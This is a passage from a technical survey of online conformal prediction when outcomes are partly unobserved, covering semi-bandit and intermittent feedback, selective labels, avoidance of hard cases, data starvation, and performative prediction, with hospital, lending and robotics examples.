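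Semi-bandit feedback makes it harder to keep the sets small. The labelled cases are the ones the sets covered, so retraining on them gives the model too few of the cases it handles badly. The system also can't fully compare thresholds after a miss. A covered case reveals the true score, and so what any other threshold would have done, but a miss at a threshold of 0.6 shows only that 0.5 would have missed too, not whether 0.7 would have been enough. This rules out methods that compute quantiles of past scores, including the original ACI.

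Ignoring the missing scores can start a feedback loop. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the system starts with a threshold of 0.9, which is correct for 90% coverage. It then receives only scores up to 0.9, and 90% of those are below 0.81. If it keeps resetting the threshold to the 90% quantile of the scores received since the last reset, coverage falls to 81%, then 73%, and reaches 31% after ten resets.

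### Finding the right threshold despite missing scores

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, avoid this loop for independent draws from one distribution. Their method, Semi-bandit Prediction Sets (SPS), works as follows:

1. Start with the full set.
2. After a covered case, record the true score. After a miss, record the current threshold instead.
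3. Choose the threshold that covers a share 1 − α of the recorded scores plus a safety margin.
4. Never raise the threshold again.

The substitution in step 2 works because a quantile depends on how many scores lie above it, not how far above they lie. If the current threshold is at or above the ideal one, every missed score is also above the ideal one.

With probability at least 1 − 2/T, no set is smaller than the ideal set in any of the T rounds. If the loss changes smoothly with coverage, the total excess loss from overly large sets grows only like √(T ln T).

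The safety margin after t rounds is √(ln T / t). With a 90% target and T = 10,000, it exceeds 10 percentage points for about the first 920 rounds, so the method has to output full sets in those rounds. The margin is still 3 points at the end of the run.

Ge and colleagues tested SPS on image classification, document retrieval and auction pricing, with 10,000 rounds and a 90% target. SPS reached the target on all three tasks. The original ACI, which updated its quantiles only after covered cases, fell short on all three. A version of ACI with shrinking steps, which moves the threshold directly and needs only the coverage bit, also reached the target on every task, but it took longer because its step size didn't suit the range of the scores. This supports the coverage-bit argument for a single threshold. None of the tested methods had a group guarantee.

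SPS can't recover if cases become harder, because its threshold never rises. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) handles changing data by treating K possible thresholds as the arms of a bandit problem. The method draws a threshold at random, favouring those that have done well. After a covered case, it evaluates all K thresholds. After a miss, it evaluates only those that would have given the same set or a smaller one. It scores the rest as if they would have missed too, but adds a bonus that makes them more likely to be drawn.

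Their theorem limits the excess miss rate to the average regret plus a correction term. But the correction is defined to include the excess miss rate itself, so the theorem as stated doesn't limit misses, though a simpler argument does. With α = 0.15, the loss is about 0.28 when the set covers the outcome and about 0.87 when it misses, apart from a small term for set size. Always outputting the full set never misses, so it has a loss of about 0.28 per round. An algorithm with almost no regret can't have a much higher average loss than that, so it can't miss often.

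This argument gives only an upper limit on misses. If the size term and regret both go to zero, the miss rate does too, instead of settling at 15%, so the sets are too large. The limit is also very loose. With 200 thresholds and 50,000 rounds, it can't rule out a miss rate of 60%.

The method did much better than that in practice. On ImageNet photographs, with those settings, its coverage approached the 85% target on stable data and when the score function changed over time. On the aircraft wing data, its coverage exceeded the 90% target. MVP, which Yang and colleagues included as a full-feedback benchmark, was closer to the target on the wing data and had smaller sets in both experiments.

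They attribute MVP's smaller sets to the extra feedback. But the published MVP algorithm never uses that feedback, so it would have produced the same results with semi-bandit feedback. MVP would also have allowed group guarantees, whereas their own method ignores the inputs when it chooses a threshold.

### Learning from one guess

*Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2024) considers a patient whose insurer pays for only one diagnostic test at a time. The system outputs a prediction set, but the only feedback it receives is whether a single guess A was right. It draws the guess at random, with known probability π(k) for each label k.

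To estimate whether the true label is k, the method uses 1/π(k) if it guessed k and was right, and 0 otherwise. If k is the true label, the method guesses k with probability π(k), so the estimate averages π(k) × 1/π(k) = 1. For any other label, the estimate is always 0. Each label has its own threshold, and the method multiplies the threshold's ACI-style update by that label's estimate.

The guarantee applies to groups defined by the true label. For independent draws from one distribution, the coverage error for each label after T cases shrinks like 1/√T if the label makes up a fixed share of the cases and its guessing probability stays above some positive minimum. The constants are large, so with ten equally common labels, uniform guesses and 95% confidence, the random part of the bound is 39 percentage points after 10,000 cases and about 3 points after 1.5 million.

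The experiments used three image collections, with about 6,000 batches of 256 images each and a 95% coverage target. Coverage for every label approached the target, and the prediction sets shrank over time. The method provides no guarantee for groups defined by the inputs, such as patients over 80.

### Two worlds with the same records

Selective labels are a more fundamental problem. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 patients has a malignant tumour. The hospital biopsies 600 of them and sends home the other 400, whose prediction set was "benign", and nobody ever checks their diagnosis. Among the 600 biopsied patients, the prediction sets contained the true diagnosis for 540, or 90%.

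- In the first world, all 400 patients who went home have benign tumours. Overall coverage is (540 + 400)/1,000 = 94%.
- In the second world, all 400 have malignant tumours. Overall coverage is 540/1,000 = 54%.

The hospital's records are identical in both worlds, so no calibration method that relies on them can distinguish the two, however much similar data it has. The range of possible coverage is wider for groups with a larger share of declined patients. If 70% of a group's patients are declined and coverage among the rest is 90%, the group's overall coverage could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.

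A method could still guarantee 90% coverage for the declined patients, but only with nearly useless sets. As in the earlier proof about individual records, each possible answer would have to be in the set at least 90% of the time, so at least 80% of the sets would contain both "benign" and "malignant".

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about comparing algorithms with human decisions. The records generally narrow the answer only to a range, partly because a judge or doctor may act on unrecorded information. To get a single answer, the paper makes assumptions like those Zheng and Jin needed for past treatments: given the recorded information, selection is unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case has some chance of selection.

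### Checking a random sample

The hospital can make these assumptions true, for example by following up a random tenth of the patients it sent home without a biopsy. It then observes each of those patients' outcomes with known probability p = 0.1, while p = 1 for patients who had a biopsy.

If 30% of the 400 declined patients are misses, about 12 of the 40 who are followed up will be misses. Each of the 40 represents ten declined patients, so the estimated miss rate is (60 + 12 × 10)/1,000 = 18%, which is correct. Without the weights, the estimate would be 72/640, or about 11%.

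Online methods can use the same correction. Let o(t) be 1 if the system sees the coverage bit in round t and 0 if it doesn't. Each of the patient's group parameters then changes by

η × (o(t)/p(t)) × (e(t) − α).

If the outcome is seen, which happens with probability p(t), the update is 1/p(t) times its usual size, and otherwise it is zero. The update is unbiased because it equals the full-feedback update on average. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extended online conformal prediction to such intermittent labels, for robots that learn from occasional expert corrections. The probability may depend on the patient's record and, as *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) notes, on past rounds. Beyond that, it must not depend on the outcome.

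If p is the same for everyone in a group, dividing by it only increases the step size. The weights matter when p varies within the group, as it does between biopsied and declined patients.

For a single threshold and constant p, *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a bound on the expected error of

B/(ηT) + 1/(pT).

With B = 30 days, η = 0.5, p = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, this is 6 + 1 = 7 percentage points. The missing labels contribute only 1 point, but the bound is for the average over all possible random samples. In any one run, the error can be larger. Adding up the updates for group j, as in the proof for GCACI, gives

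(share of misses in group j) − α = θ(j)/(ηT(j)) + N,

where N is the average of (1 − o(t)/p(t)) × (e(t) − α) over the group's rounds. N has a mean of zero. If about a share α of the group's cases are misses, its standard deviation is about √(α(1 − α)(1 − p)/(p × T(j))). The table shows the effect for a group of 1,000 patients, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.5 days.

| p | Outcomes seen | Rise in a group's parameter after an observed miss | Standard deviation of N |
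|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.45 days | 0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.9 days | 0.9 points |
| 0.1 | 100 | 4.5 days | 2.8 points |
| 0.01 | 10 | 45 days | 9.4 points |

In the last row, a single observed miss raises the parameter by more than the longest possible error.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, tested a related update that also uses prior knowledge about the scores. The task was to locate devices from their radio signals in three buildings, which had feedback probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Over 2,400 rounds, the overall miss rate converged to the 10% target. They didn't report coverage for each building, so the experiment doesn't show whether the building with the least feedback reached the target.

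Sometimes the chance of seeing the coverage bit depends on the threshold. If a hospital transfers a patient on day 4 and her predicted upper limit was day 9, nobody there learns whether she would have stayed past day 9. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) addresses this kind of problem for AI agents that may run out of budget before finishing a task. It weights each observed miss by 1 divided by the probability that the budget lasts up to the predicted limit. In the hospital example, if 80% of comparable patients are still in the hospital's care at their limit or have already gone home, each observed miss counts as 1.25.

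### When every prediction goes unchecked

Getting a label can also mean giving up a prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must either output a set or ask for the true answer in each round. When it outputs a set, it gets no feedback on whether the set was correct. The method asks at random, in a share T^(−1/3) of the T rounds, and uses the answers to estimate how well each possible threshold would have done.

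The method's expected coverage is at least β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3), where β is a chosen level, M is the number of thresholds and T is the number of rounds. Rounds with a question count as misses. With 32 thresholds, coverage can fall short of β by up to about 23 percentage points over 8,584 rounds, or about 5 points over a million. The guarantee holds for any sequence fixed in advance, but it applies only to coverage over all cases together.

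In one test, the system classified prompts to a language model as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. Its classifier was 79% accurate on ordinary prompts and 59% accurate on prompts rewritten to evade detection. The new method received only about 5% of the labels, but its prediction sets were only slightly larger than those of ACI, which received every label, at comparable coverage.

### Group guarantees with missing outcomes

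No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to prove group-conditional coverage for online predictions when some outcomes are missing. According to *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), researchers have mostly studied intermittent feedback separately from methods that adapt to local differences between cases. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) calibrates by group, but it groups patients by which inputs are missing, and the outcomes of its calibration patients are known.

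The existing proofs suggest what such a guarantee would look like. If groups don't overlap, the hospital can run a separate threshold for each one, and the bound above applies with the group's own number of rounds in place of T. For overlapping groups, repeating the sum-of-squares argument for GCACI with the weighted update and constant p limits the expected excess or shortfall of misses in each group to

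√(T × [k(1 − α)²/p + 2(1 − α)B/η]).

The only change is that k, the number of groups, is divided by p. In the earlier example with 20 groups, η = 30 and a group with 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, the bound was 42 percentage points. With p = 0.1 it is 128 points, which guarantees nothing. However, GCACI did much better than its bound in experiments with full feedback. POGO can't simply use the weighted update, because multiplying a bet by 1/p could leave a gambler with negative wealth.

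All of this depends on knowing p. With a fixed calibration set, the hospital can instead estimate p from past records. *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (2025) describes an earlier procedure that remains valid in large samples if the estimates of either p or the outcomes are consistent. But the hospital cannot tell from its records whether p depends on the unseen outcome.

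Random follow-up can fail for the same reason if some patients don't respond. Suppose the hospital contacts patients at random, but those whose prediction sets missed the outcome are half as likely to answer as the others. The updates settle when the sets miss for 10% of the patients who answer, which means they miss for about 18% of all patients.

A hospital that controls the sampling can follow up a larger share of patients in some groups than in others, because the weights correct for the difference. In a group of 100 patients, following up one in ten gives N a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Following up half takes 40 more follow-ups and reduces the standard deviation to 3 points.

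## What happens when the system can avoid hard cases?

In the examples so far, how the hospital used its forecasts didn't affect which patients arrived. Many systems have some control over which cases they face. A hospital can transfer patients whose stays it can't predict, a chatbot can decline a question, and a delivery robot can take the street with fewer pedestrians. Each choice changes the mix of cases, and that alone can bring average coverage to its target.

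In the original 1,000-case example, the sets covered 20 of the 100 hard patients. Suppose the hospital starts transferring most hard patients, so only 10 of its next 1,000 patients are hard, and the sets cover 2 of them. To reach 900 covered cases, the sets now need to cover only 898 of the 990 easy patients.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard patients | 100 | 10 |
| Coverage of hard patients | 20% | 20% |
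| Coverage of easy patients | 97.8% | 90.7% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage reweighted to the original mix | 90% | 83.6% |

The last figure, 83.6%, is 0.9 × 0.907 + 0.1 × 0.2. Coverage fell for easy patients and didn't improve for hard ones, but the overall figure stayed the same. ACI would produce this result without anyone intending it, because it lowers the threshold whenever coverage is above target. With one threshold for everyone, coverage for hard patients would then drop below 20%, so 83.6% is, if anything, too high.

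### Conformal Decision Theory

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, dropped prediction sets and calibrated decisions directly. A number λ controls how cautious the system is, with lower values meaning more caution. Each round produces a loss ℓ(t) between 0 and 1, and the system then sets

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t)),

where ε is the target for the average loss. This is ACI's update with the sign reversed, because here a lower number is the safer one.

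Suppose the hospital scores each patient's difficulty between 0 and 1, admits those with a score below λ, and transfers the rest. A miss has a loss of 1, and any other outcome, including a transfer, has a loss of 0. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers λ by 0.045 and any other round raises it by 0.005.

The theory assumes that enough caution brings the loss down. Formally, there must be a level λ_safe and a number of rounds K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K rounds in a row, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε. K allows for delay, since a robot may need several steps to change course. The loss bound follows in four steps:

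1. Adding up the updates gives an average loss of ε + (λ(1) − λ(t+1))/(ηt). The average can stay above ε only if λ keeps falling.
2. λ moves by at most η per round. Before it could drop below λ_safe − Kη for the first time, it would have to spend K rounds below λ_safe.
3. The average loss over those K rounds is at most ε, so λ can't be lower at the end of them than at the start. It therefore never drops below λ_safe − Kη.
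4. After t rounds, with t at least K, the average loss is at most ε + [(λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

At λ = 0 the hospital transfers everyone and has no loss, so λ_safe = 0 and K = 1. Starting from λ = 1, the bound is 0.1 + 21/t, or 12.1% after 1,000 patients.

The experiments from 2023 illustrate how caution lowers the loss. In one, a simulated robot crossed a busy square among pedestrians replayed from a video, who couldn't react to it. The controller reached the goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at the three larger step sizes, but it collided at the smallest. A planner that steered around ACI prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and also collided. The most conservative planner stayed 6.3 metres from the nearest person on average and never reached the goal.

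In another experiment, a robot picked items off a conveyor belt, with a target of at most 5% failed grasps. The controller met the target by slowing the belt. The simulation's formulas imply that the failure rate is 5% at a quarter of full speed, where the robot attempts about 5 items per round instead of 10. A simulated trading agent kept its losses below 25% a year, partly by not trading when its forecast was too uncertain.

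The loss bound holds even when the system's choices affect which cases come next, because the proof allows any sequence. But each ℓ(t) is the loss from the system's decision on a case it met, so the sum leaves out cases it would have met had it chosen differently. Lekeufack and colleagues describe their guarantee as an average over the observed history.

The average can also include rounds in which the system did very little. If the hospital transfers 500 of 1,000 patients and misses 100 of the other 500, its average loss is 10%, but its miss rate among admitted patients is 20%. The update partly counteracts avoidance because every transfer raises λ. The hospital will therefore eventually try harder patients again, unless misses among admitted patients already bring the average loss to 10%.

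### Data starvation

Group-conditional coverage can help, because 90% coverage in every group gives 90% under any case mix. But the guarantee is weak for small groups, because a group's error bound shrinks only as that group gets more cases. With 20 groups and 10,000 patients, POGO's bound allows zero coverage for any group with fewer than about 36 patients.

If a group's visits stop, its bound stops shrinking and its threshold stops improving. In the earlier GCACI example, the sets began to cover hard patients only after 107 misses. Suppose the staff transfer every hard patient after the first 20 misses. The hard group's parameter stays at 4.5 days, because it moves only when a member of the group arrives. The threshold for hard patients therefore stays near 5.5 days, 87 misses short of the point where the sets would begin to cover them. The staff avoid these patients because coverage was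 poor, and coverage can't improve without data from them.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives everyday examples of the same loop. Hiring algorithms learn only about the people a company hired, and lending algorithms only about the people who got a loan.

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated the lending case. One group made up 15% of applicants, and the initial training data left out every member who had repaid. The lender retrained its model in each of 12 periods but never approved anyone from the group. With representative initial data, it approved 59% of the group.

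The lender could not see the problem in its own data. The model ranked a random repayer above a random defaulter 80% of the time on that data, but 67% of the time on an unbiased sample.

### When avoidance is the right choice

Avoiding hard cases is sometimes right. A bank should refuse a loan that the applicant can't repay, and a drone should stay out of a storm. Chien and colleagues accept that persistent refusal can be justified, but they object that the lender can't tell justified refusals from unjustified ones, because it never sees what the refused applicants would have done.

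Whether avoidance is justified depends mainly on whether the system has a harmless fallback and is free to refuse the case. The trading agent can skip a trade at no cost and has no obligation to make one. An emergency department is not free to turn patients away, and anyone it turned away would still be ill. For a robot, even stopping can be unsafe. In the pedestrian experiment, the ACI planner's prediction sets sometimes grew so large that the robot had to stand still, and people walked into it.

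When a fallback has a cost, whether to use it can depend on how much coverage could improve. Suppose a miss costs the hospital 10 and a transfer costs 3. While the system misses on every hard patient, transferring them is cheaper. At 90% coverage, keeping a hard patient would cost only 1 on average. To reach that coverage, the hospital in the starvation example would have to accept 87 more misses, each costing 7 more than a transfer, for a total of 609. It would then save 2 per hard patient and recover the 609 after about 305 more of them. If the hospital sees 1,000 hard patients a year, both stages together would take less than five months.

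This calculation leaves out the cost of reserving beds for much longer intervals. If that cost exceeds 2 per patient, the hospital should keep transferring them.

### Reporting the cases the system refused

A hospital can reveal avoidance by reporting coverage on a fixed reference mix of patients, such as those who originally sought care, as in the last row of the first table. It should choose this mix before the run so that no one can pick one afterwards to make coverage look better.

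The figure is only as accurate as the group estimates used to compute it. With 10 hard patients and a true coverage of 20%, the estimate for that group has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Reweighting also assumes that the 10 are typical of the original 100. If the hospital kept the 10 mildest cases, their coverage would overstate the coverage for the other 90.

The report should also list refusals separately. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, the hospital transfers 90 of the 100 hard ones, and the sets cover 819 of the remaining 910, or 90%.

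| How transfers count | Reported coverage |
|---|---|
| Left out | 90.0% |
| As successes | 90.9% |
| As misses | 81.9% |

Earlier work has used all three conventions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) defines the error rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the system answered. In *Performative Risk Control* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues simulated a lender that either approves an application automatically or sends it to human review, and they gave reviews a loss of zero. Skalse and colleagues let their system ask for the true answer instead of predicting it, and counted those rounds as misses.

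Giving every refusal a high loss breaks the assumption behind Conformal Decision Theory that some safe level of λ keeps the loss within its target, ε. If a transfer has a loss of 0.2 and ε is 0.1, each transfer lowers λ, which leads to more transfers, and even transferring everyone leaves the loss above ε. The hospital is better off limiting refusals separately and publishing the refusal rate for each group.

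Publishing abstention rates by group matters because they can differ greatly between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a classifier abstain generally raises its average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Abstention could still work well for models that are equally accurate across groups without it.

### Visit floors and cautious defaults

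Reporting reveals starvation, but ending it requires a visit floor, a minimum share of each group that the hospital admits regardless of the forecast. If 1,000 hard patients a year seek care, a 10% floor gives 100 visits and a POGO bound of 40 percentage points. A 50% floor reduces the bound to about 13. Direct measurement needs fewer visits. If coverage is 90%, an estimate from 100 random visits has a standard deviation of 3 points. The hospital should choose the patients it admits under the floor at random with known probabilities, which also allows inverse-probability updates.

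A small floor produces labels slowly for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of refused applicants and a lender approves a random 1% of refusals, it gets one label from the group per 10,000 refusals. In the simulation by Chien and colleagues, this rate of random approval raised the group's approval rate from zero to 15%. Also telling refused applicants what they could change to qualify raised it to 53%, assuming everyone followed the advice.

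Exploration can also harm borrowers, since one who gets a loan at random and defaults ends up with a damaged credit record. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) therefore limits both how often a lender explores and how far below its usual cut-off it goes. Applicants below the lower limit still produce no data, so some starvation remains.

A cautious default protects the few patients who do get in. Suppose the groups don't overlap and the hospital runs ACI separately in each, starting from a threshold of B = 30 days, the largest possible error. The threshold can rise at most one step above B, so by ACI's telescoping sum, the number of misses after n patients in the group is at most

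αn + 1 − α,

for every n. With α = 0.1, the first 10 hard patients include at most one miss, instead of the 8 in the earlier table.

The drawback is that the intervals stay wide for a long time. With η = 0.5, each covered patient lowers the threshold by 0.05 days, so lowering it from 30 days to 18 takes 240 hard patients. Very wide intervals also give planners a reason to transfer these patients, so the hospital still needs a visit floor. But staff can now see starvation on the first day, because it shows up as wide intervals instead of uncounted misses.

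### Exploring from a safe policy

A hospital that transfers most hard patients may want to admit more without taking on too much risk at once. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy known to be safe and use its records to decide how far a new policy may depart from it:

1. Cap the new policy's probability of each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
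2. Reweight the recorded losses by how much more or less often the capped policy would take each action. Add a worst-case loss for the next case.
3. Raise β from a very small value and stop before the weighted average loss exceeds α.

Suppose the safe policy admits 10% of hard patients and the new one would admit 80%. With β = 1, the capped values are 0.1 for admission and 0.2 for transfer, so the hospital admits 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or a third, of hard patients.

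The expected loss is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one recorded case were different. In a sequence-design test, over 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals soon broke the constraints. The method controlled this rate, and moderate limits slightly improved the results, probably because the system wasted fewer trials.

The method requires the safe policy to take every action at least occasionally. A hospital that never admits hard patients has no records of them to reweight, so safe exploration depends on a visit floor too. The guarantee also holds on average over all patients, and assumes that the mix of patients seeking care stays the same.

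### When the population reacts

Sometimes the system's choices change the cases it faces. Applicants adjust their finances to suit a lender's rule, and other drivers respond to a cautious self-driving car. Researchers call this performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a distribution shift in response to deploying a model.

The effect on coverage can be large. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) simulated three vehicles that planned around each other using prediction sets. With a target miss rate of 10%, calibrating once gave a miss rate of 40.4%, because the vehicles drove differently after they started using the sets. Recalibrating over four rounds reduced this to 11.0%, and retraining the forecasting model each time reduced it to 7.1%. Without retraining, however, the sets started changing again when the process ran longer.

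With two vehicles, calibrating once made the miss rate too low rather than too high. It was 0.3%, against a target of 15%, and the sets were so wide that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other.

Recalibration repairs coverage only after the population has reacted. Another approach is to allow for the reaction in advance. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin to the safety distance around pedestrians, in proportion to how much the car's plan is about to change. Li and colleagues do something similar for a decision threshold. They start from a setting with zero loss and loosen it in steps, each time requiring

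observed loss + sampling error + τ × (size of the step) ≤ α,

where τ is an upper limit on how strongly the population reacts. Both methods keep every step safe with high probability, but they need a safe starting point and a limit on the reaction, which the user has to know or estimate.

If the data distribution reacts too strongly to changes in the model, no method can give a general coverage guarantee. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, measure the strength of this reaction by L, the largest change in the distribution per unit of change in the model. They want correct coverage at a stable point, where retraining on the resulting data no longer changes the model.

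In the lending example, L depends on how much a loan changes the chance of default and how many applicants are near the cut-off. If a loan changes that chance by 20 percentage points, and each 0.01 of the score scale contains at most 3% of applicants, L is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The amount of data needed grows like 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.6 requires about 6 times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires about 100 times as much.

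At L = 1 or above, every method fails in some environment, unless its sets contain every possible answer. Suppose a model publishes a forecast of the default rate. In one world, the actual rate is always one point above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99%. In another, it is always one point below, down to a minimum of 1%. Retraining pushes the forecast to 99% in the first world and 1% in the second. At any given forecast, the actual rates in the two worlds differ by at most two points, and if that gap is made small enough, a limited sample can't distinguish them. A set containing only "default" would have 99% coverage at the first world's stable point and 1% at the second's. This is a worst-case result, so a particular system with L above 1 may still be manageable.

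*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies shifts caused partly by the model and partly by external factors, such as a change in lending rules during a recession. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) covers lenders whose model changes the population and who see outcomes only for the applicants they accept.

Coverage at a stable point is still an average over whatever population the system has produced. If all the hard patients in the first example go elsewhere, the hospital can have a stable model and exactly 90% coverage. On the original mix of patients, its coverage could be anywhere from 81% to 91%.
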